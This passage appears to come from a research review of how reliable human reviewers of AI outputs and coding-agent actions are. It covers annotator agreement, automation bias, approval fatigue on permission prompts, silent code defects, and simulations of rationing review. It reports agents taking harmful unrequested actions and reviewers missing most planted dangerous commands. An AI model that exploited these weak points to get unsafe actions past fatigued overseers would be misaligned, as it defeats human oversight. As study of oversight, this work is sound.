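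Other parts of the paper's account are less well supported. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, and the paper infers that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. But the ICC was slightly positive, so the raters had a weak tendency to rank the answers in the same order. The alpha is negative because they used such different parts of the scale. The paper also contradicts itself on the harm scores, describing 5 as the best score on every scale but interpreting C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 as signs that C saw more harm. If 5 meant least harmful, C considered the answers safer than the others did and was strict only about quality. No psychiatrist rated the same answer twice, so the study can't show how much each one's own ratings would have varied.

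Differences in strictness matter less when reviewers compare answers than when they rate them, because a strict and a lenient reviewer can still prefer the same answer. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had annotators judge aesthetic quality both ways. On a five-point scale, individual annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of extreme scores each gave ranged from 10% to 81%. Each annotator's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.71 to 0.87 when they gave ratings and at 0.78 to 0.92 when they made comparisons. Comparisons would not have settled the dispute about boundaries, though, which was about what an answer must contain to be acceptable.

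### What a single winner leaves out

Comparisons also force people to choose when they might accept both options. The Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues avoided this by asking participants to mark each of three answers as acceptable or not and explain why. The prompts came from topics in Malaysian online discussions, such as whether a private company should use the national language. In 70% of cases, the participant accepted more than one answer.

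Chua and colleagues then calculated what would remain if a pipeline kept only the most accepted answer to each prompt.

| Position of the answer | Prompts where it wins | Prompts where a majority accepts it | Total acceptances | Acceptances lost when only winners count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 79 | 212 | 30% |
| B | 36 | 80 | 220 | 55% |
| C | 14 | 73 | 193 | 80% |

Counting only winners makes A look four times as successful as C, although most participants accepted both about equally often. B had the most acceptances but came second in wins. The way the study broke ties may explain some of this. At least two answers tied for first place in 44 of the 107 prompts, and a rule that favoured the earlier answer would have favoured A.

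The paper calls this loss "preference-validity compression" and argues that the discarded answers were valid from another point of view. For a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted an answer giving practical advice. Two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations, but the training target would leave this second answer out. Recruiting more varied participants wouldn't prevent this if the pipeline still kept only one answer.

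Here too, people may have accepted answers more or less at random. Chua and colleagues reply that participants who accepted more answers were no less likely to agree with the majority. This check is weak because each participant's own vote counts towards the two-out-of-three majority. With random acceptance, 88% of the answers a person accepted would still have majority support. On a stricter test, multiple answers won unanimous acceptance in 21% of prompts, close to the 18% or so that random acceptance would produce. The written reasons are therefore better evidence for different points of view than the counts are.

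### Whether an answer expresses a preference

All these studies assume that the person had an opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, dispute this. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some answers express a stable preference, which the person would report again later or under a different wording.
2. Some people construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.
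3. Some people have no preference and answer because the task demands it.
4. Standard pipelines treat all these answers alike.
5. So developers should check what the answers measure before deciding how to combine them.

The evidence comes mainly from two datasets in which people give scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM they rate chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms they rate how harmful prompts are. Stable preferences seem common in PRISM. In 80% of the 683 cases where one person rated nearly the same thing twice, the two scores differed by less than 15 points. But two annotators can each score consistently while interpreting the question differently. For example, one may always read "helpful" as "informative" and the other as "emotionally supportive".

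As evidence of constructed preferences, Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores on pairs of PluriHarms prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning. In 17% of cases, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a differently worded request about manipulating boron levels. The best objection is that unstable preferences are still preferences, since a model can learn that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts weakly prefers A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when people are weighing real considerations, but not when their answers depend on irrelevant wording. The comparison used only three equivalent pairs, so the 17% may reflect those prompts more than annotators in general.

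The idea of a non-attitude comes from a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people's answers to the same political question varied almost at random over time. In PRISM, one person scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Of 44 identical repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points, Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 57% to non-attitudes and 32% to constructed preferences. They counted every inconsistent rating of generic content as a non-attitude, so they can't rule out the simpler explanation that people pay less attention to greetings. They respond that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks and judge clear cases reliably.

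In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and leaving out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness. However, the scale stops at 100, so annotators who score most prompts near the top have little room to be inconsistent. Whether removing the inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model remains untested.

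### Asking the same person twice

Showing reviewers the same item twice can help separate error from lasting differences between people. If a reviewer passes the kettle refund on Monday and fails it on Thursday, the cause is probably a slip or a close call. If two reviewers each give the same verdict both times and still disagree with each other, they are probably applying different standards, although one of them may be making the same mistake twice.

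In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants asked a chatbot questions and compared two answers to each, one of which drew on stored facts about them. Although they were judging their own preferences, the ten who returned after three days to judge 75 pairs again chose the same answer 68% of the time. They repeated 74% of their "much better" choices and 59% of their "slightly better" ones, though with so few pairs this gap could be due to chance. The researchers therefore trained and tested their reward model only on strong preferences. Anthropic's 2022 dataset also left out the weakest preferences. This probably makes the remaining labels more consistent, but the model then learns nothing directly from close calls.

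*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate how similar two chatbot answers were, and later showed them some pairs again in reverse order. The annotators largely repeated their own ratings. They agreed with each other fairly well about similarity of form (a rank correlation of 0.69) but less about meaning (0.45). Given their self-consistency, much of the disagreement about meaning seems to reflect lasting differences in how people judge it.

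Discussion can also uncover errors. The researchers who reached 95% agreement on summaries after talking may have pointed out things that others had missed, but they may also have deferred to one another. Jafari and colleagues avoided a longer calibration session because, they argued, it might measure conformity instead of independent judgement.

### Wording, order and changing standards

Beck's doctoral dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), treats annotation as a kind of survey and tests whether familiar survey effects occur in it. In one experiment, people judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. They found hate speech in 41.3% of tweets when both questions were on one screen. With separate screens, the figure was 46.6% if the hate-speech question came first and 39.3% if it came second. Native English speakers also labelled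 more tweets hateful than non-native speakers did.

The order in which annotators see items affects their labels. Annotators rated a tweet as less hateful if they had just seen a worse one. They also became slightly less likely to call tweets hateful or offensive as the task went on. In an earlier paper, *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found clear evidence in three datasets that one item influences the label on the next, sometimes making the labels more alike and sometimes less.

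Beck recommends showing items in random order. Many review queues instead put the most suspicious traces first, so a moderately bad refund may look acceptable after a run of terrible ones. If every reviewer sees the same order, they may all make this mistake.

Reviewers can also change their standards deliberately. In 2024, Shankar and colleagues studied nine practitioners who were grading language-model outputs to build automatic graders. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helps them work out what their criteria are, which the researchers called criteria drift. The study was small and qualitative, so it shows that criteria can change but not how often. For example, a support manager might start by checking only the refund amount, then notice after twenty traces that the agent never asks for evidence. A manager who adds that criterion has to regrade the earlier traces.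 In a repeat test, this drift would look like inconsistency, even when the later verdict is better.

### What agreement can show

Reviewers can reach a high kappa by making the same mistake. Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 often preferred answers that contained web links, even when the links didn't work. They weren't expected to check facts, so several of them could easily have agreed on the wrong answer. A reviewer who gives the same score twice can also be wrong both times. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) reports that a language model was more consistent than people when each scored sections of 50 research papers twice, but cautions that this doesn't make the model's scores more accurate.

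Reviewers can disagree because the question is badly put. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compared two ways of collecting preferences about chatbot answers. Crowdworkers agreed 61.7% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately. Presumably, people giving an overall preference weighed the two qualities differently. Separate questions make the labels more consistent, but developers then have to decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety.

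Kappa can also be close to zero when reviewers rarely object. Two annotators checking test cases for *PairPref* (2026) agreed on 97.75% of 400 judgements, yet their kappa was −0.01, because chance alone would have produced 97.77% agreement. The figures imply that the two raised nine objections in total, never to the same case. A team that looked only at raw agreement would miss that its reviewers had agreed on none of the cases that might need fixing.

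## Experiments: reviewers under time pressure and heavy load

In most agreement studies, people judge each item before seeing anyone else's answer. Reviewers in a working pipeline often see a machine's answer first, such as an automatic grader's score next to a trace, and may have dozens of items to get through. Experimenters have measured two problems that can result. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion against the evidence or one's own judgement. Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many approval requests.

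### When the machine answers first

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse-gas figures. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, with an emissions figure above each table, and marked each figure as correct or incorrect. An AI had supposedly extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them themselves to control the errors.

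The researchers varied three things at random. Some participants who rejected a figure had to enter the right one, while others only had to reject it. The first three figures were either all right or all wrong. Half the participants could earn a 75 pence bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%. The researchers then scored everyone on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

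People who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer suggestions. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, compared with 66% for the others). A review form that demands an explanation for "wrong" but not for "correct" would probably have a similar effect. Since most of a shop's refunds are fine, its reviewers' measured accuracy could even rise while they approved more bad refunds. Beck and colleagues suggest having different people judge and correct the items, so that rejecting an item creates no extra work for the person judging it.

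Neither the first three figures nor the bonus made a clear difference to later answers. The researchers acknowledge that ten tables may be too few for people to form a habit or get tired.

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about their attitudes to AI. Those who liked AI more accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Something else about these people could explain the link, but a company that asks its most enthusiastic AI users to check its agent may be choosing weaker reviewers.

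The kind of error affected how often participants caught it far more than any of the three manipulations did. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of errors that broke the rules for what counts as a valid figure. Similarly, a support worker can easily spot a 600-dollar refund for a 60-dollar kettle, but needs to know the policy to spot a refund that breaks it. Participants may therefore have missed many of the errors because the task was hard rather than because they trusted the machine. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many mistakes the suggestions caused.

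### Testing a model against labels it has influenced

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) did include such a group. In this preregistered experiment, 350 crowdworkers (410 in another version of the paper) tagged excerpts from community conversations. The main part used 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people read each excerpt and chose from 20 tags, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism".

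One group worked without AI suggestions. The other three saw tags suggested by GPT-4, which appeared as a line of text for one group, as the same line with a note that it came from AI for another, and as highlighted answers on the form for the third.

| | Working alone | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's tags that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's tags that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
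| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the majority's tags | 0.47 | 0.79 (text suggestions) |

Suggestions did not save time. The assisted groups took seconds longer, possibly because they also had to rate the suggestions. Assisted participants felt more confident in their answers. They failed simple comprehension checks no more often than the others, so they had not stopped reading altogether.

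The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and extra tags. GPT-4's tags were identical in both columns, so its score rose only because the answer key came from people who had seen those tags. The score of Llama, another language model, likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the answer key came from people who had seen Llama's tags.

Datadog's review screen shows the automatic graders' results, which creates the same risk. If reviewers look at a grader's result before giving their own verdict, comparing the two will overstate how good the grader is. The reviewers will also agree with one another more often, so a rising kappa won't reveal the problem.

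The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude about the conversations. Reviewers working unassisted found, by majority vote, that 4 excerpts mentioned basing vaccine decisions on data, compared with 19 when they saw text suggestions.

This doesn't prove that the assisted labels were worse. The crowdworkers were not specialists, and those working alone had only low or moderate agreement with each other, so GPT-4 may have reminded them of tags they had overlooked. Labels from experts who had not seen the suggestions could settle this. But even if the assisted labels were better, they could not provide an independent test of GPT-4.

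Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo found less distortion in a smaller study, *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*. They had 18 annotators mark where events began and ended in ambiguous videos and label them, for example as normal or abnormal. AI suggestions cut the average time by 23% and made annotators more consistent, but their work matched a human consensus about equally well with and without help, possibly because the suggestions mainly helped people agree on start and end points. The sample may also have been too small to detect a modest shift in the labels.

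### Deadlines

The drift-diffusion model predicts that people under time pressure make decisions based on less evidence. They may also rely more on a machine's advice, which is quicker to read than the evidence.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. They estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later they judged the same images again with an AI model's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

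The researchers measured how far each expert's answer moved toward the AI's estimate. An expert who said 20% alone and 26% after seeing an AI estimate of 32% had moved halfway, which gives the AI a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017).

Giving the AI some weight was sensible, since the experts' estimates were more accurate with its help. The table shows their average error in percentage points.

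| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

Errors were larger with the countdown in both rows, but the countdown's main effect was not significant (p = 0.19). A separate one-sided test on the unaided estimates was significant (p = 0.045).

Rosbach and colleagues measured harmful reliance using a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, which one kind of DNA test requires. They counted cases in which an expert's unaided estimate was on the correct side of the cut-off, but the AI's estimate and the expert's assisted estimate were both on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, with 19 cases under each timing condition. The average error in these cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without, so the researchers conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent.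 The evidence for greater severity is weak, because with only 19 widely varying errors in each condition, a gap of 8 points could easily be chance.

Another weakness of the design is that nobody judged the images twice without the AI. People's estimates vary between occasions, and the researchers' weight counts a change in either direction as reliance. If haste makes estimates less stable, the weight could rise even when the AI has no additional influence. Some of the 38 reversals may also be ordinary variation near the cut-off.

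In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 crowdworkers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, a task at which people are barely better than chance. For each of 24 reviews, the workers gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The researchers selected the reviews so that the AI judged half of them correctly.

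In the baseline condition, participants earned 50 cents for each correct answer. Under time pressure, they earned this only for correct answers given within 30 seconds. Some participants saw just the AI's verdict, and some also saw the words that had influenced it. Others read a justification that ChatGPT had written for the verdict, whether or not the verdict was right.

Time pressure slightly reduced accuracy and did the most harm among people who read ChatGPT's explanations. They became less likely to correct their own mistakes when the AI was right, and less likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong. Haste seems to have made people worse at telling good advice from bad. Haduong and Smith believe instead that hurried people relied on the AI more, and one participant reported simply following it on timed reviews. But if people had generally copied the AI more often, they would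 also have corrected more of their own mistakes.

Participants took an average of 20 seconds under the deadline and 30 seconds without it, so many of them rushed more than they needed to. In a third condition, wrong answers cost 80 cents. The penalty made people spend 40% longer on their first answer but hardly changed their accuracy.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), participants solved logic puzzles by following rules to choose medicines for sick aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable second-best one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the recommendation immediately, others saw it only after giving a first answer, and others got a mixture. The timer allowed 60 seconds per puzzle, but nothing happened when it ran out. The researchers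 measured over-reliance as the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people followed.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between blocks with and without the timer. Among those who saw the recommendation immediately, over-reliance was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.13). The researchers noticed that people who started without the timer worked differently in their next untimed block, after experiencing the timer. They then ran a second experiment in which 316 people each worked with or without the timer for the whole session. This time, the timer increased over-reliance on immediate recommendations (p = 0.008). Under time pressure, people who answered first and saw the AI's recommendation afterwards over-relied on it less. Accuracy was similar for all types of AI help.

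If habits formed under a deadline persist, removing the deadline won't by itself restore careful review. However, practice could also explain why people worked faster in later untimed blocks.

These studies conflict on whether haste makes people rely more on AI. Under time pressure, the pathologists gave the AI's estimates more weight, as did the puzzle-solvers in one of two experiments, but some readers of hotel reviews made less use of its correct advice. The quality of the advice may explain part of the difference, since the pathologists' AI was usually helpful and the hotel-review AI was no better than chance. The hotel-review participants also gave their own answer just before seeing the AI's, which made their own easier to stick with. None of the deadlines resembles the pressure of a long queue, where reviewers can take as long as they like over any one item but have many more waiting.

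### One dangerous command

People who supervise coding agents face a long queue of small decisions. Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask most users for permission before it ran commands or edited files. In August 2026 the company switched new sessions on several subscription plans to "auto mode", in which an automatic check blocks risky commands and lets the rest run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared this check with human reviewers.

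Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

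The testers denied 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automatic check blocked 937 (89%). The published counts are enough to work out how often the two overlapped.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester denied it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having the testers review everything the check allowed would have stopped only 6 more commands, or 5% of those the check missed. At their overall catch rate, they would have stopped about 16. People tended to be worse at spotting the commands that the check missed, so they are a weaker backup than their overall rate suggests.

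Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check's catch rate stayed the same. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue explains a small part of the failure. Testers who had seen few prompts still missed about 83% of dangerous commands, so asking people less often would leave most of the problem unsolved.

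Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results and published them in the announcement of the change they support. It also decided which commands counted as "clearly dangerous" and built the check that looks for them. An outside group could repeat the experiment with its own commands.

The artificial setting could bias the results in either direction. The testers had no work of their own to lose, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than an ordinary user in the middle of a project.

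Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the check in this experiment. That rate matters because a reviewer who denied every command would have caught all 1,053. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a previous version of the check, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In the post, Anthropic also describes switching to auto mode as arguably a step back for someone who reviews every action carefully. The later experiment doesn't contradict this, since few of the testers seem to have reviewed that carefully.

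The strength of the evidence on fatigue depends on how the dangerous command's position was chosen, and Anthropic says only that it came "partway" through. If the software chose the position at random, the extra prompts probably caused the decline. Otherwise, the people who saw the command after 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, for example because they approved everything quickly and so got through more prompts. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in the early and late groups.

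The company also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the sessions and found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

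### Prompts and plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, though the earlier post put the figure at 93%. They may still be reading the prompts, because if 99% of commands are safe and wanted, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task, so they are willing to object to some things.

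Users may find plans easier to judge because a plan describes what the agent intends to do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most approval prompts in current products show a bare command on a single line. But the 39% doesn't measure how well people detect danger, since users may reject a plan just because they want something else. Anthropic has not published a test with dangerous plans.

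*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) shows how a short command can hide what it does. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in the file. The paper analyses 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't include enough information. Incident reports don't cover the prompts that people handled well, so we can't tell from these numbers how often review fails.

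Many people deal with the load by avoiding the prompts. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Users who do this make one general decision instead of judging each command, so a pipeline that recorded every command as an approval would overcount their judgements.

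### What an approval reveals

Suppose a team uses approval decisions to teach an agent which commands are dangerous. We can use the experiment and the production figures to estimate roughly what the agent would learn. We assume that 1% of commands are dangerous and that reviewers deny 13.6% of these and 3% of safe commands. The 3% comes from the overall rejection rate in production, which should be close to the rate for safe commands if dangerous ones are rare.

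Out of 100,000 commands, 1,000 are then dangerous, and reviewers approve 864 of them. They also approve 96,030 of the 99,000 safe commands. The chance that an approved command is dangerous is

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{864}{864 + 96{,}030} = 0.9\%.$$

The chance that a command was dangerous was 1% before the review, so the team learned almost nothing from the approval. The denials cover 136 dangerous commands and 2,970 safe ones, so about 96% of them block safe commands.

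The table shows the same calculation for testers at different stages of a session and for the automatic check. The check's row is only a rough guide because its false-alarm rate, 0.4%, is the one Anthropic reported for the earlier version on other data.

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands denied | Safe commands denied | Chance that an approved command is dangerous | Share of denials that fall on safe commands |
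|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester, early in a session | 17% | 3% | 0.86% | 95% |
| Tester, average | 13.6% | 3% | 0.89% | 96% |
| Tester, after 50 prompts | 5% | 3% | 0.98% | 98% |
| Automatic check | 89% | 0.4% | 0.11% | 31% |

The assumption that reviewers deny 3% of safe commands barely affects the result for approvals. If they denied only 0.5%, the chance that an approved command was dangerous would still be 0.87%. But the share of denials that fall on safe commands would drop to 78%, so a team should measure how often its reviewers deny safe commands before it relies on denials.

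Training an agent to imitate approved commands would therefore do little to make it safer, because the approved set contains nearly as large a share of dangerous commands as the original set. Training it to avoid denied commands would mostly steer it away from safe ones. Methods that correct for the rarity of denials can make this effect stronger. With 97 approvals for every 3 denials, the weights that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO would give each denial 22 to 32 times the weight of an approval.

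Many denials of safe commands are still useful. A user may reject a harmless command because they want the agent to use a different tool or stop wasting time, and the agent should learn from that. A pipeline that treats every denial as a warning about danger misreads these cases. Asking reviewers for a short reason would separate preferences from safety concerns, but Beck and colleagues' experiment suggests that the extra work would also reduce the number of denials.

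People approved 86% of dangerous commands and 97% of safe ones. A classifier trained on these decisions would score dangerous commands lower, which is some help, but it would still predict approval for both. It would also give an equally low score to any harmless command that one user in seven rejects out of annoyance.

Repeated decisions about the same kind of command provide more evidence than a single decision. If 20 average testers independently approved it, the odds that it was dangerous would fall to a tenth of what they were. If all 20 had already answered 50 prompts, the odds would fall only to two thirds. Real reviewers also share blind spots, so their approvals are weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

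### Confidence in work that is wrong

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers know when they have not checked something properly. In the study, 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed the checks that the researchers provided, and a comment explained why. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run their own examples and question the agent, and they moved on when they were satisfied.

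Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 usable cases, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, averaging 4.30 compared with 4.12 in the first of two rounds. A team would gain very little by giving more weight to confident reviewers.

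Most participants did try to check the code. The researchers followed each case from the first check to the final result.

| Stage | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through these stages. In one task, the agent had to write code to total a customer's charges, and its version ignored refunds. Rerunning the example provided or asking the agent to "check" its work would probably not reveal this. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The largest loss in the table comes from people who ran general checks like the first two without asking what could go wrong in the particular task. In five cases,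 people produced the evidence they needed but did not see what it meant.

Dissanayake and colleagues also asked participants how thoroughly they had checked. These ratings were more informative than confidence, averaging 4.14 for fixed defects and 3.49 for missed ones. People used the scale differently, so the ratings were useful mainly for comparing one person's tasks with each other. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Part of that gap must be time spent repairing the code, so a long review is not necessarily a careful one. Among Beck and colleagues' crowdworkers, time on the task had almost no simple correlation with accuracy.

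After the first round, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. In the second round they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were more often relevant and they understood the results better. Practice may have contributed to the improvement. Their confidence in code that was still wrong did not fall significantly.

A visible failure may also have made people more alert, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, people reviewing an agent that usually works will quickly lose the alertness they gain from an occasional obvious mistake.

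The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, as the rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the billing task. Skill seemed to matter too. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but these groups had only six and seven people. The tasks were much shorter than most professional work. Reviewers of a large project would have more places to look and might miss more, but they would also know the code and face the consequences of a mistake.

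## Simulations of how to spend limited review time

Reviewing one action uses attention that the reviewer may need for the next. If a shop's agent proposes 125 actions a day and the person on duty can check about 25 carefully, the shop has to decide which ones to send for review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents acting too fast for people to keep up. Researchers have mostly used simulations to study how to choose which actions to review. Simulations can replay the same day under many rules, but they rely on assumptions about how tired people behave.

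### When to ask a person

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated the review of 125 coding-agent actions, such as installing a package or deleting files with a disguised command. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. Fixed rules gave the clear cases a risk score from 0 to 100, and a language model scored the rest. The software runs actions that score below a threshold and escalates the others, pausing them and asking a person.

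Asking about a safe action carries a penalty of 1, while letting an action through carries a penalty of 5 if it needed approval and 50 if it should have been blocked. Suppose an action has a probability p of belonging to the "block" group and is otherwise safe. Letting it run carries an average penalty of 50p and asking a perfect reviewer carries a penalty of 1, so asking is worthwhile when p is above 2%. With penalties like these, the threshold with the lowest penalty in Turan's test escalated almost everything. But if the reviewer catches only one dangerous action in five, asking prevents only 10p of the average penalty, so p has to be above 10%.

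Turan then made the reviewer tire. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\, \ell - C)\big).$$

The capacity C is the number of reviews the person can do before their reliability starts to fall. With C = 25, they catch everything in the first 25 reviews, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

| Capacity C | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are escalated |
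|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating every action does worse because the extra reviews tire the reviewer. With C = 25, the average chance of catching a dangerous action is just under two thirds over 80 reviews and just under half over 125. The higher catch rate over 80 reviews outweighs the harm from the few dangerous actions that skip review.

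Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and notes that the harm from over-escalation follows directly from that assumption. No people took part. The three "reviewers" who disagreed about which actions were risky (a kappa of 0.52) were language models told to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance, so the instructions produced some of the disagreement. All the results come from one small set of actions labelled by one person. Two thirds of those actions are dangerous, far more than in ordinary work, so a team can't adopt 64% as a target.

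The choice of threshold makes little difference when reviewers miss most dangerous actions from the start of a session. If we use the catch rates of Anthropic's testers (17% early in a session, 5% after 50 prompts) and assume that a tenth of dangerous actions skip review at the 64% threshold, the simulated reviewers catch about 11% of dangerous actions at that threshold and 10% when everything is escalated.

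Sorting the queue could remove the problem in Turan's model. If the reviewer sees the riskiest actions first, adding low-risk ones at the end can't affect the earlier decisions, and having a tired reviewer check those is still better than leaving them unreviewed. A team can sort stored traces this way, though this introduces the order effects that Beck found. It can't sort live approvals, because each agent is waiting for an answer.

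When several agents share one reviewer, a question from one delays the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this situation and recommends penalizing each question for the attention it uses, so that agents search for the answer themselves when the reviewer is busy. It also recommends letting agents withdraw questions they have since resolved. Under the best policy, allowing withdrawals leads agents to ask more often but improves the overall result, so the number of questions is a poor measure of how well agents use the reviewer's time.

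### Learning to defer

Turan's simulation builds on research into learning to defer, in which software learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a human expert. Most methods assume the expert is equally reliable all day. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models the delays that build up when too many cases go to people, but assumes every human review is perfect.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drop this assumption. Their method, FALCON, is designed to get as many cases right as possible while keeping the share sent to the expert within set limits. The simulated expert's performance improves during a warm-up, peaks and then declines along an S-shaped curve. For each case, the software receives an image and the number of cases the expert has already handled, then chooses between the expert and an AI classifier.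 They train the software with PPO, using a penalty that grows whenever it uses the expert too much or too little.

The tests used four image sets, in sessions of 100 or 200 images. On the Cifar100 set, FALCON averaged 74.0% accuracy across different divisions of the work, and the best rival averaged 71.0%. FALCON led by 0.9 to 1.5 points on the other three sets. When each method could train on the fatigue pattern it would face, FALCON led by 0.8 points with an expert who barely tired and by 5.0 points with one who tired quickly.

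All the experts were simulated. One check used a published curve for radiologists, whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms, but applied it to images of colon tissue. The simulated expert's error rate depended only on workload, not on the difficulty of the image. Real reviewers may still handle easy images well when tired, in which case the software should keep sending them some easy cases.

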